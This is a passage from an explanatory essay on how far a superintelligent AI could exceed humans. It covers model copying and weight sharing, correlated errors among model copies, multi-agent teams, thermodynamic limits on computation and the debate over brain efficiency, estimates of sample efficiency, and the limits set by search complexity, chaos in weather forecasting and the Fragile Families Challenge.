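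The benefit of a larger working memory is harder to estimate. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's mental simulations tend to involve about three causes and six steps, and argues that an AI could run much more detailed ones. He also suggests that an AI could follow several lines of thought at once while another part of it kept track of the overall question. But one of his examples suggests that a good simulation may not need more detail. A professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism because he had the right three variables: inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less expert people could name only two of these and could not simulate anything.

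Many successful scientific theories use only a few variables. That may be because the world is often simple, or because people find only the theories they can hold in mind. If the second explanation is partly true, a mind that could relate twenty things at once would find useful theories that people have missed, though nobody knows how many. These would most likely be in subjects such as cell biology and economics, where many causes act together.

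### Copying an expert

It takes more than twenty years to raise and train each new surgeon or physicist, but a trained AI model is a file that can be copied. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each occupies two terabytes, which a network link of 10 gigabits a second can transfer in under half an hour. Once one copy has become an expert in tax law, its owner can have a thousand such experts if there are enough chips to run them.

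Copying a capable AI system would remove one of the main reasons expert work is scarce, even if no copy were better than the best human. The best human diagnostician sees a few thousand patients a year, and everyone else sees someone less able. Copies of a single system could see every patient. But if the system misreads a certain kind of scan, every copy will misread it, whereas a thousand human doctors would make somewhat different mistakes.

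### Merging what the copies learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, considers shared learning the greatest advantage of digital minds. People can pass on what they learn only in words, and he estimates that a typical sentence carries about a hundred bits. They can't copy the changes in their synapses, because no two brains are wired the same way and synapse strengths that work in one brain wouldn't work in another. Identical copies of a neural network can exchange the changes in their weights directly.

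Copies of a model with the same weights each process different data and calculate how their weights should change. The computers then average these changes and apply the average to every copy, so each copy also learns from the data the others processed. Developers already train large models this way on thousands of chips.

Comparing raw bits exaggerates the advantage of sharing weights over speaking. At 39 bits a second, the average rate for speech, a person would need about 13,000 years to recite the 16 trillion bits in a trillion weights, but most of those bits do not change in any useful way when a model learns a new fact, and a teacher can explain a fact without reciting everything in her brain. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that eight groups of chips could train a model about as well as usual while communicating 500 times less, so the copies evidently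 need to exchange much less than Hinton's figures suggest. Shared weights would also transfer skills that people can't put into words, and so can't pass on at any speed, such as a radiologist's sense that a scan looks wrong.

Merging gets harder as the copies diverge. If they learn separately for a long time, their changes may conflict, and averaging them can produce a copy that is worse than either. For example, a copy that has learned to follow English law should not simply be averaged with one that has learned to follow French law.

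As far as their developers have disclosed, the leading general-purpose models in 2026 do not learn from their work in this way, because their weights stay fixed while people use them. Even if a million copies hold conversations in a day, none of them learns anything lasting from the others. Some products save written notes about a user or a project and put them in the context window later, which gives the model information to consult but not a new skill. Developers also use some conversations to train later models, but those lessons are shared only when a new version comes out. Narrower systems have come closer to what Hinton describes. Cursor, which makes programming software, reported in 2025 that it was updating, several times a day, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, based on which suggestions users had accepted.

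### How much a thousand copies can add

A group makes better estimates than one person when its members' errors cancel out. Copies of one model tend to make the same errors. If each of *N* estimates has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the error in their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

Averaging a hundred estimates with uncorrelated errors reduces the variance a hundredfold. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging even an unlimited number only halves it, so a million copies of a forecasting bot would do no better than two independent forecasters. Using different models does not fully solve this problem. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.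 The errors of the more accurate models were especially similar.

Having many copies of a model helps much more when somebody can recognise a right answer. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues had a model attempt real programming problems with automatic tests. It solved 16 per cent of them with one attempt each, and with 250 attempts each, at least one was right for 56 per cent. On problems without such tests, where the researchers chose among the answers by vote, the gains levelled off after about a hundred attempts. A thousand copies therefore help more in mathematics and software than in history or politics, where good answers are harder to tell from bad ones.

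Agents that work together also have to communicate. Sixteen agents form 120 pairs, and a thousand form nearly half a million. Chen Qian and colleagues connected more than a thousand agents in networks of different shapes and found that quality rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off as agents were added. In December 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams in 180 combinations of model, task and organisation. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 81 per cent better than one agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Amdahl's law predicts that extra workers will not speed up such a task, but these teams did worse than a single agent because communicating used up effort that one agent could put into the problem.

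A project from February 2026 shows both effects. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. They produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of about $20,000. While there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, each copy could work on a different one. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. This was a single enormous task, and all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's work, so they achieved no more than one copy would have. They became useful again after Carlini used an existing compiler for most of the kernel's files and left each copy a different set of files to work on.

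## The physical limits of computation

Faster thinking, larger memories and more copies all need more computation, and physics limits how much a machine can do with a given amount of energy and space. The energy limit allows far more computation than brains and present chips achieve, but people disagree about how much of that gap anyone could ever close.

### The least energy a bit can cost

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM (not the psychologist of the same name who estimated human memory), worked out the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0. Before the reset the cell could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. The second law of thermodynamics does not let the total number of possible arrangements of matter shrink, so the surroundings have to gain the possibilities that the cell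 lost, which they do by absorbing heat. The least heat is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to

$$1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 310 \times 0.693 \approx 3 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{joules per bit}$$

Ordinary arithmetic erases bits, because nobody can recover two numbers from their sum. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) allows about ten erasures for each operation on 8-bit numbers. Sixteen bits go in and eight come out, so the operation loses eight, plus a few more in the intermediate steps. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ such operations a second, the least power it could run on is

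$$10^{15} \times 10 \times 3 \times 10^{-21} = 3 \times 10^{-5}\ \text{watts}$$

The brain uses about 20 watts, nearly 700,000 times the physical limit. This agrees with Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is about six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, from the limit.

### How much the brain computes

The figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second is much less certain than Landauer's limit. It comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many arithmetic operations a second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software.

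His main method is to count signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a spike every one to ten seconds, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second. A computer might need one operation to imitate the effect of each spike, or a hundred if the details matter and the synapse is also learning. This gives an estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation by comparison with computer vision. A program that classifies ten images a second needs about 10¹⁰ operations a second. He scaled this up to the whole brain by guessing what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how far the program falls short of human vision. The resulting estimates run from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which fits the first range, but he describes his inputs as "very made-up".

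The true figure could be higher, because the branches of a single neuron may do complicated calculations. But counting parts can also greatly overestimate computing power. Carlsmith applied the same method to a computer chip with 20 billion transistors running at a billion cycles a second. Counting one operation per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, about 200,000 times what the chip can actually do.

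He concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10²¹. Over his main range, the brain uses between 7,000 and 70 million times the minimum energy. At 10²¹ operations a second, with ten erasures each, the minimum would be 30 watts, which is more than the brain has, so a brain computing at that rate could not be doing anything like ordinary digital arithmetic.

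Jess Riedel, a physicist whom Carlsmith interviewed, considers it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020). David Wolpert, another physicist Carlsmith interviewed, says the brain uses so much energy that we should presume evolution has highly optimised it, though he adds that we are "basically clueless" about how it computes (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). Both could be right, because evolution may have made neurons about as energy-efficient as neurons can be, given the noise in thin axons, while leaving them far less efficient than the best possible hardware.

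### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Jacob Cannell disputes the gap of six orders of magnitude. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he argues that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the best that a conventional computer of its size could do, because working machines can't get close to Landauer's minimum.

If a machine represents a bit with only the minimum energy, thermal noise will make the bit wrong about half the time. Cannell thinks a reliable bit takes about one electronvolt, roughly 50 times the minimum.

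Cannell then considers how synapses perform multiplication, which they do by letting through more or fewer charged particles. The number of particles varies at random by about its square root, so a synapse needs about 256², or 65,000, particles to distinguish the 256 levels of 8-bit precision. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000. At a tenth of an electronvolt per particle, the brain's synapses would need between a tenth of a watt and one watt.

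The last part of Cannell's argument is about wiring. He models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which loses up to one electronvolt when it passes on a bit. The brain has about a million kilometres of wiring. If the average wire carries ten bits a second, the wiring uses about one watt in total, and he estimates that the whole brain uses ten. If he is right, by the time a machine matches the brain on the same energy, most of the possible hardware improvement will already have been made, so the machine can't get far ahead by designing better chips.

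*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) responds to each step. A reliable bit must hold more energy, but a machine could in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. A machine also doesn't have to multiply by counting particles. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally has a minimum energy of less than a third of an electronvolt, compared with about 6,000 electronvolts for Cannell's method. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

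The wiring argument did worst under examination. In 2023 Cannell and two others put up prizes for the best technical arguments about his claims, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports what the winners said. One of them took a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long and calculated how much information it could carry. With one watt going in at one end, 0.906 watts turn into heat on the way, and the cable can carry about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is

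$$\frac{0.906\ \text{W}}{1.6 \times 10^{11}\ \text{bits/s} \times 10^{5}\ \text{mm}} \approx 6 \times 10^{-17}\ \text{joules per bit per millimetre}$$

Cannell's lower bound is 10⁻¹⁴, more than a hundred times as much. Another winner, Steven Byrnes, explained that the tile model is wrong because a wire is not a row of separate bits to copy. When a chip raises the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises along the whole wire at practically the same time. The contest's organiser had once given a talk on Cannell's view, but by the end of the contest he was much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid. He judged the entries as a layman, however, and awarded the prizes for new arguments rather than correctness.

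The cable is more than two centimetres thick and could not replace the wires in a chip. It is a counterexample to the claim that physics sets the bound, but it doesn't show how to build anything better. Cannell replied to his critics that he had meant only conventional computers, which throw away the energy in each bit. Recovering that energy requires reversible computing, in which a machine can run each step backwards. Almost nobody is trying to build such computers, and Wolpert says that statistical physicists regard the idea as a non-starter. Cannell may still be right that engineers will find it hard to do much better than the brain per watt, but this doesn't follow from any law of physics.

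A machine can also use more power than a brain. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* points out that birds fly very efficiently for the calories they eat, but aircraft cross the Atlantic faster because they burn cheap fuel. One reply in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* considers a server that needs 1,000 times the brain's power to do the same work. That server would use 20 kilowatts, which costs two dollars an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, far less than most experts charge. The brain's energy efficiency therefore doesn't limit what a machine connected to the grid can do.

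### Forethought's 23 to 32 orders of magnitude

Forethought, an organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, has tried to estimate the total room for improvement. It measures this in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it.

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 (range 9 to 15) | Learning in a human lifetime, plus a judgement about how far brains could be improved on |
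| Better chips | about 6 | Landauer's limit |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | about 5 | AI's present share of electricity, and the sunlight available |
| More chips, with all the Sun's energy | 9 more | The Sun's total output |

Together, the improvements multiply to 23 orders of magnitude with energy from Earth alone, or 32 with all of the Sun's energy. Forethought calls its work a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. It also leaves out regulation and diminishing returns, either of which could stop progress long before it reaches physical limits.

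The software estimate begins with the computation a person uses to learn while growing up, which Forethought puts at 10²⁴ operations. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 30 years to do that many. Forethought assumes that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations, on the supposition that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of the model's operations is as useful as one of the brain's, people learn with 100,000 times less computation, so software could become at least five orders of magnitude more efficient. An earlier estimate by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because brains are not the best possible learners. People spend little of their lives in concentrated study, the material they learn from could be much better, and evolution probably didn't find the best algorithms.

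This is the weakest of the estimates. The figure of 10²⁹ is extrapolated from earlier models. If a model equal to a person needed only 10²⁷, the software estimate would fall by two orders of magnitude. The uncertainty in Carlsmith's estimate for the brain could move it by two orders of magnitude in either direction. The comparison also makes a model's training look more wasteful than it is, because it treats that training as equivalent to one person's education, although a large model learns dozens of languages and something about nearly every profession. The additional 4 to 10 orders of magnitude are a judgement about learning methods that nobody has built.

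The estimate for chips has a firmer basis. If each operation erases ten bits, Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, and Forethought says today's chips perform about 10¹³. That leaves room for a gain of 6.5 orders of magnitude, but Forethought expects current chip technology to deliver only about two of them.

Nvidia's published specifications suggest that 10¹³ was slightly too high for the chips of early 2025. The H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second at 700 watts, or 3 × 10¹² per joule. Its successor, the B200, does about 4.5 × 10¹² per joule, and gets close to 10¹³ only with 4-bit numbers, whereas Forethought calculated the limit for 8-bit ones. Correcting this raises the remaining room from 6.5 to 6.8 orders of magnitude. (On Carlsmith's central estimate the brain does about 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, roughly ten times as many as the B200.)

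The assumption of ten erasures per operation matters more. Carlsmith estimates that with current multiplier circuits, an ideal computer could do only about 10¹⁹ operations a second on 20 watts, which implies about 700 erasures per operation. Unless engineers find circuits that erase fewer bits, the room for improvement falls to about five orders of magnitude.

The production estimate depends on energy supply. In early 2025 AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. Forethought thinks that share could grow a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together these make a factor of 300,000. The factor of 3,000 is extreme. Humanity's total energy use is about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and 3,000 times that is about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, more than today's solar panels could collect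 if they covered the whole planet. The final nine orders of magnitude require surrounding the Sun with collectors. Astronomers know the Sun's output well, so the number is a reasonable physical limit, but it is not evidence that anyone could build the collectors.

### Size against speed

Even a machine with unlimited energy has to wait for signals to cross it. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes a millisecond to travel 10 centimetres, most of the way across a brain. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time. An electronic mind that thought at human speed could therefore be the size of a small country without suffering longer delays, relative to its thoughts, than a brain does. A mind that thinks *s* times as fast has to be *s* times smaller:

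$$d = \frac{300\ \text{km}}{s}$$

If signals travel at the speed of light, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed has to fit within 30 metres to keep its delays in proportion to those of the brain's fastest nerve fibres. At a million times human speed, it has to fit within 30 centimetres. Signals in real wires travel at about half the speed of light, which halves these sizes. But most nerve fibres are much slower than the fastest ones, so a mind that tolerated the brain's more typical delays could be perhaps twenty times larger.

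A building 30 metres across has plenty of room for computers, so at that speed heat is likely to be a problem before distance is. Hardware as efficient as the brain would use 200 kilowatts to run one brain's worth of computation 10,000 times as fast. Cannell calculates that a brain sped up a millionfold would use ten megawatts and, at its present size, become hotter than the surface of the Sun. That would be true if it could lose heat only by radiation. A critic replying to Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* notes that water can carry heat to a larger surface elsewhere, and calculates that a very fast flow through pipes with a total cross-section of 100 square centimetres could remove 400 megawatts.

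Memory is a more immediate obstacle to running a single mind very fast. Cannell observes that in 2021 a single graphics processor could do about as many operations a second as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory. Storing one brain-sized network would therefore take about 1,000 processors. Together they could run 1,000 copies of the network at human speed, but they could not run one copy 1,000 times as fast, because they would spend most of their time fetching the network's numbers from memory. Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* reports that over 20 years the arithmetic speed of processors rose 90,000-fold, while the speed of moving data to and from memory rose only 30-fold.

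A mind too large for its speed could still work, but its parts would have to think separately and exchange messages, as colleagues do. At 10,000 times human speed, two halves on opposite sides of the Earth would wait about seven minutes of their own time for a signal to pass between them, even if it went straight through the planet at the speed of light. Machines on opposite sides of the Earth's orbit would wait nearly four months. Most of Forethought's last nine orders of magnitude could therefore add members to a collective superintelligence but would do little for any single fast mind.

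### From computing power to ability

Effective compute measures a mind's inputs, so estimating how far a superintelligence could exceed people also requires knowing how much capability those inputs produce. The known relationships don't extend far enough to tell us. In 2020 OpenAI found that a language model trained with ten times the compute has about 11 per cent lower loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. If this rule held for 12 orders of magnitude, loss would fall to about a quarter of its present level. The rule must fail at some point because human writing is not fully predictable, which makes some of the loss irreducible.

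It is hard to say what 11 per cent lower loss means for a model's abilities, so an Asterisk article compares actual models instead. GPT-2 tended to repeat itself after about a paragraph, while GPT-4, with thousands of times the compute, did well on the bar exam. People could recognise that improvement because they had exams to measure it. In games, researchers can measure how much playing strength each doubling of compute adds, even above the human level, but they can't infer the rate for physics from the rate for chess. Compute is an unreliable guide to ability even among people, whose brains all run on about 20 watts but differ enormously in what they can do.

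A trillionfold increase in computation, or twelve orders of magnitude, might produce a mind whose mathematics no human could follow but whose forecasts of next year's elections were barely better than the best human forecasters'.

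## How much can be learned from the same evidence

More computing power only helps a mind that knows how to use it. Two doctors can read the same notes and examine the same patient for ten minutes, and only one of them recognises the disease. She got more out of the evidence, without thinking faster or having more information. A mind far better at this than any human would be what Bostrom calls a quality superintelligence.

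### What experts can do

Sotala divides human expertise into recognising patterns and running mental simulations. He illustrates recognition with a case from Gary Klein's research, in which a fire lieutenant and his crew were spraying water on a kitchen fire in a one-storey house. The water had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. As soon as they had left, the floor collapsed into a basement he had not known about, where the main fire was burning. He could not explain his decision and at first thought it was extrasensory perception. Klein attributes the decision to experience, which had given the lieutenant precise expectations of a kitchen fire that this one did not meet.

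With more time, the lieutenant might also have simulated a fire starting below the floor and seen that it would explain the heat, the quiet and the water's lack of effect.

Making a simulation explicit, as well as more detailed, can improve it, because an explicit model is easier to correct than an intuition. The professor who forecast Poland's economy with three variables went wrong partly because the government was more cautious about closing unproductive plants than it had said it would be. Someone with an explicit model can add that caution as a fourth variable and run the model again.

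Pattern recognition improves with practice, but only if people find out when they are wrong. Sotala cites a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants among the experts who perform well, and psychiatrists, court judges and stockbrokers among those who perform badly. A weather forecaster faces much the same task every day and soon learns whether she was right. A parole officer never learns what the prisoners he kept in prison would have done if released, and a machine that studied a million parole decisions would have the same problem.

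A machine could make more use of good feedback than people do. Strong chess players improve by studying a grandmaster's game, guessing each move before they look at it, and working out what they missed when they guess wrong. People can do this only for a limited time because it is tiring. Sotala suggests that an AI with enough computing power could treat everything it observes this way. It could also practise on records, for example by predicting the next message in an old online conversation and then checking.

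Differences among people suggest that more ability keeps improving results, at least within the human range. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 talented people for decades. According to Sotala, 3.8 per cent of those in the lowest quarter of the top 1 per cent earned patents, compared with 7.5 per cent of those in the highest quarter and 19 per cent of a group selected at the one-in-10,000 level. Schooling and ambition probably explain part of the difference, but the patent rate does not level off at the top.

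### Learning from a lifetime of words

Humans clearly learn language from far less evidence than machines do. Researchers estimate that a child hears between 2 and 7 million words a year. In 2024, Meta reported training Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and in 2025, Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3.

| Learner | Approximate number of words |
|---|---|
| Child, by age 12 | 24 to 84 million heard |
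| Young adult, by age 20 | 40 to 140 million heard |
| Llama 3.1 | 11 trillion |
| Qwen3 | 27 trillion |

The models' totals are roughly 100,000 to several hundred thousand times the young adult's. Including the young adult's reading does not change the ratio much, since an hour a day for ten years adds only about 55 million words.

The comparison is unfair to the models, partly because they learn far more languages and subjects than any child does. A child also learns from sight. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, which would give a four-year-old about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, as much as the text used to train Qwen3. But most of that is repetition, and children who are blind from birth still learn to speak fluently. Evolution also gave the child a head start, but it has to be compact because the human genome holds at most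 about 6 billion bits. It is perhaps a good way of learning rather than a store of facts.

Researchers have tried to close the gap by training models on about as much data as a human gets. In the BabyLM challenge, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues reported in 2023, teams trained models on no more than 100 million words. On the contest's tests, which mostly covered grammar and basic language understanding, the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues trained models on about 200 million tokens, with no limit on computing power. They went over the text many times, kept the models from memorising it, and combined the predictions of several models. Their results matched what a standard method would achieve with about five times as much text.

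A fivefold gain is small compared with a 100,000-fold gap. The BabyLM results show that models can learn grammar without trillions of words, but no published model has acquired anything like an educated adult's knowledge and reasoning from the amount of language an adult has heard and read.

After its long training, a model can learn some new things quickly. Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the one person tested, who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that models gain mostly from the example sentences in such a book and little from its explanations of grammar. Machines can also match people's learning speed in simple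 games. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues built a system that, after the equivalent of two hours' play, scored slightly above a human tester on the median of 26 Atari games.

In 2026, people therefore still learn from scratch far more efficiently than AI systems do, though not always when learning one more thing on top of what each already knows. Their lead matters most where there are few records to learn from, as with a rare disease or a new field of science. It is also good evidence that learning can be much more efficient than it is in current AI, since brains already learn that way. But it does not show that brains learn as efficiently as possible, and people differ widely in how much they learn from the same lesson.

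### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky argues that an ideal reasoner could learn far more than humans do from the same evidence. His story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to flicker, transmitting a coded picture of about 4 million bits, and another picture arrives every ten years. Scientists spend the decades in between analyzing them, and after a few pictures they have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe.

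He concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can infer, since each additional bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Even at that rate, twenty well-chosen bits can pick out one theory from a million equally likely ones, and a single frame of video has millions of bits.

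Most of those bits have no bearing on gravity, however. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, written by a computational physicist, calls the claim wrong or at least misleading, and takes it to mean that the machine has seen only the three frames. On that reading, the frames are not enough to establish even Newtonian gravity. A parabola can be drawn through any three heights at three different times, so three frames cannot show that the apple's acceleration is constant, let alone that gravity weakens with the square of distance.

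The frames also cannot distinguish Newton from Einstein. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped at the first frame has fallen about 2.2 centimetres by the third. Near the Earth's surface, the corrections that general relativity makes to Newton's theory are of the order of one part in a billion, which here comes to

$$7 \times 10^{-10} \times 2.2\ \text{cm} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-11}\ \text{metres}$$

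This is less than the width of an atom. When two theories predict the same pictures, a reasoner of any intelligence cannot use the pictures to choose between them and has to fall back on which theory seemed more likely beforehand. In Yudkowsky's own story, a planet of geniuses studies the first picture for years but cannot rule out either of two theories until the second picture eliminates one.

Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity. This is a weak claim about the ideal reasoner he describes, which would be considering the theory before it received any data. That reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, which starts with every theory that a computer could run, gives simpler ones more weight, and adjusts the weights as data arrive.

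As Yudkowsky says, nobody can build such a reasoner, because it would need infinite computing power. Even if the list included only programs of 1,000 bits, there would be about 10³⁰¹ of them, too many for a real mind to go through one by one. A real mind has to guess which theories are worth testing, and the theoretical ideal doesn't show how good such guesses can get.

Yudkowsky's broader point, that a better mind could learn more from the same evidence, still holds. Einstein finished general relativity in 1915, but much of what he used had been available for decades. Galileo knew that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate, Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry in the 1850s, and astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. A better mind might have found general relativity years earlier from these facts. But they included generations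 of careful measurements of Mercury, which a webcam pointed at an apple could not provide.

### Searches that double

Some questions are hard even when all the information is available. Suppose that a company has 50 possible sites for warehouses, and the value of each depends on which others it opens. There are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a quadrillion, and every extra site doubles the number. If the only method is to try them all, a computer 10,000 times as fast can handle only 13 more sites in the same time:

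$$\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$$

Even an improvement of 32 orders of magnitude, Forethought's estimate with all the energy of the Sun, would add only 106 sites.

Most specialists expect that such problems have no general shortcut, but nobody has proved it. Whether one exists is the P versus NP problem. Quantum computers would not remove the difficulty. The best quantum method for searching without any structure to exploit takes about the square root of the usual number of steps, so it could handle about twice as many sites in the same number of steps.

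People seldom need the best answer to the hardest case. Finding the shortest route through a set of towns is a problem of this type, yet Keld Helsgaun has found a route through 1.9 million of the world's towns that is at most about 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest. A superintelligence could hardly improve on it, but it could gain more where people's approximations are poor. Working out the shape of a protein is a hard search even in simplified models, but in 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many shapes almost as accurately as laboratory experiments could. It had learned from public databases of known proteins, which biologists had been able to study for years.

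For some problems, an approximate answer is useless. An encryption key with 127 of its 128 bits correct still won't decrypt the message. To read it, a superintelligence would have to find a flaw in the cipher or get the key from someone who had it.

### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster's error doubles every *T* days, starts at size ε and makes the forecast useless once it reaches size Δ, the forecast lasts for

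$$t = T \log_2 \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

If errors in a forecast double every *T* days, measuring the starting state ten times as accurately extends the forecast by about 3.3*T* days, however accurate the measurements already are. With a doubling time of one day, a tenfold improvement adds just over three days and a thousandfold improvement adds about ten.

The atmosphere may be even harder to predict. In the standard theory, errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, and then spread to those systems. Each improvement in measurement would then extend forecasts by less than the one before, and no improvement could extend them past a limit that meteorologists have usually put at about two weeks.

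Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge that figure. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast from the standard reconstruction of the atmosphere and compared it with the actual weather. They then calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes, and repeated the process many times. The changes, which were about as large as the usual uncertainty in such reconstructions, cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and every forecast improved. In 61 longer runs, the adjusted forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33.

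The researchers had to know the later weather to find the right starting states, so these are not forecasts in the ordinary sense. Vonich and Hakim say that nobody yet has a way to find those states in time to make a forecast. Some of the gain came from correcting GraphCast's own faults. When they gave the adjusted starting states to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the average improvement peaked at 21 per cent on the fourth day, when GraphCast's was 62 per cent.

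A follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), supports this interpretation. Adjusting GraphCast while leaving the starting state unchanged reduced the error by a similar amount, so a better fit to past weather doesn't prove that the estimate of the starting state is more accurate. When Vonich and Hakim kept only the changes to the starting state that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts, the size of the improvement was much more similar in the two models.

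*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. AI weather models do not show the very rapid growth of tiny errors that physical models show, and the study traces this to training data that leave out small and fast events. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time made useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead. The version that steps forward one hour at a time, whose errors grew more like those in physical models, made useful forecasts only two days ahead. An AI model thus forecasts large weather systems well partly because it has learned the average effect of small disturbances without following each one.

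Vonich and Hakim reply that their adjusted forecasts followed the real atmosphere, not just another run of the model. They infer that small disturbances may have only a weak effect on large weather systems. They may be right, but the adjustments might also have absorbed the effects of later small disturbances that nobody could have measured at the start. Until someone finds such starting states without using later data, the experiment is better evidence that the two-week limit is uncertain than that the true limit is a month. Even if the limit doubled, forecast length would still grow only with the logarithm of accuracy, so a superintelligence would have to multiply the accuracy for each extra stretch of forecast.

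In the same field, people mistook a limit of one method for a limit of the data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Current AI models do it with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that the forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today and copy what happened next, whereas neural networks learn general rules of how weather develops and can apply what happened in one region to another.

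### What the data leave out

Chaos makes prediction hard even with excellent measurements, and measurements of people's lives often leave out what matters. The best-known test of how well life outcomes can be predicted is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. It used a study that had followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. The organisers gave 160 research teams the data collected from each child's birth to age nine, with almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 families. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, whether the family had been evicted, and how much material hardship it faced.

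The teams saw the outcomes for half of the families and could use any method they liked. The organisers scored their predictions on families whose outcomes had been kept secret. A score of 0 meant the predictions were no better than predicting the average for everyone, and 1 meant they were perfect. The best entries scored about 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. Because the measure uses squared errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than it would be from predicting the average.

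The best entries used complicated methods but were only slightly better than a simple statistical model with four variables. Three of the variables described the mother at the time of the birth, and the fourth was usually an earlier measurement of the outcome. The teams also tended to be wrong about the same families, whichever method they used. This suggests that they had extracted most of the predictive information in the data, and that a far more intelligent entrant would not have scored much higher.

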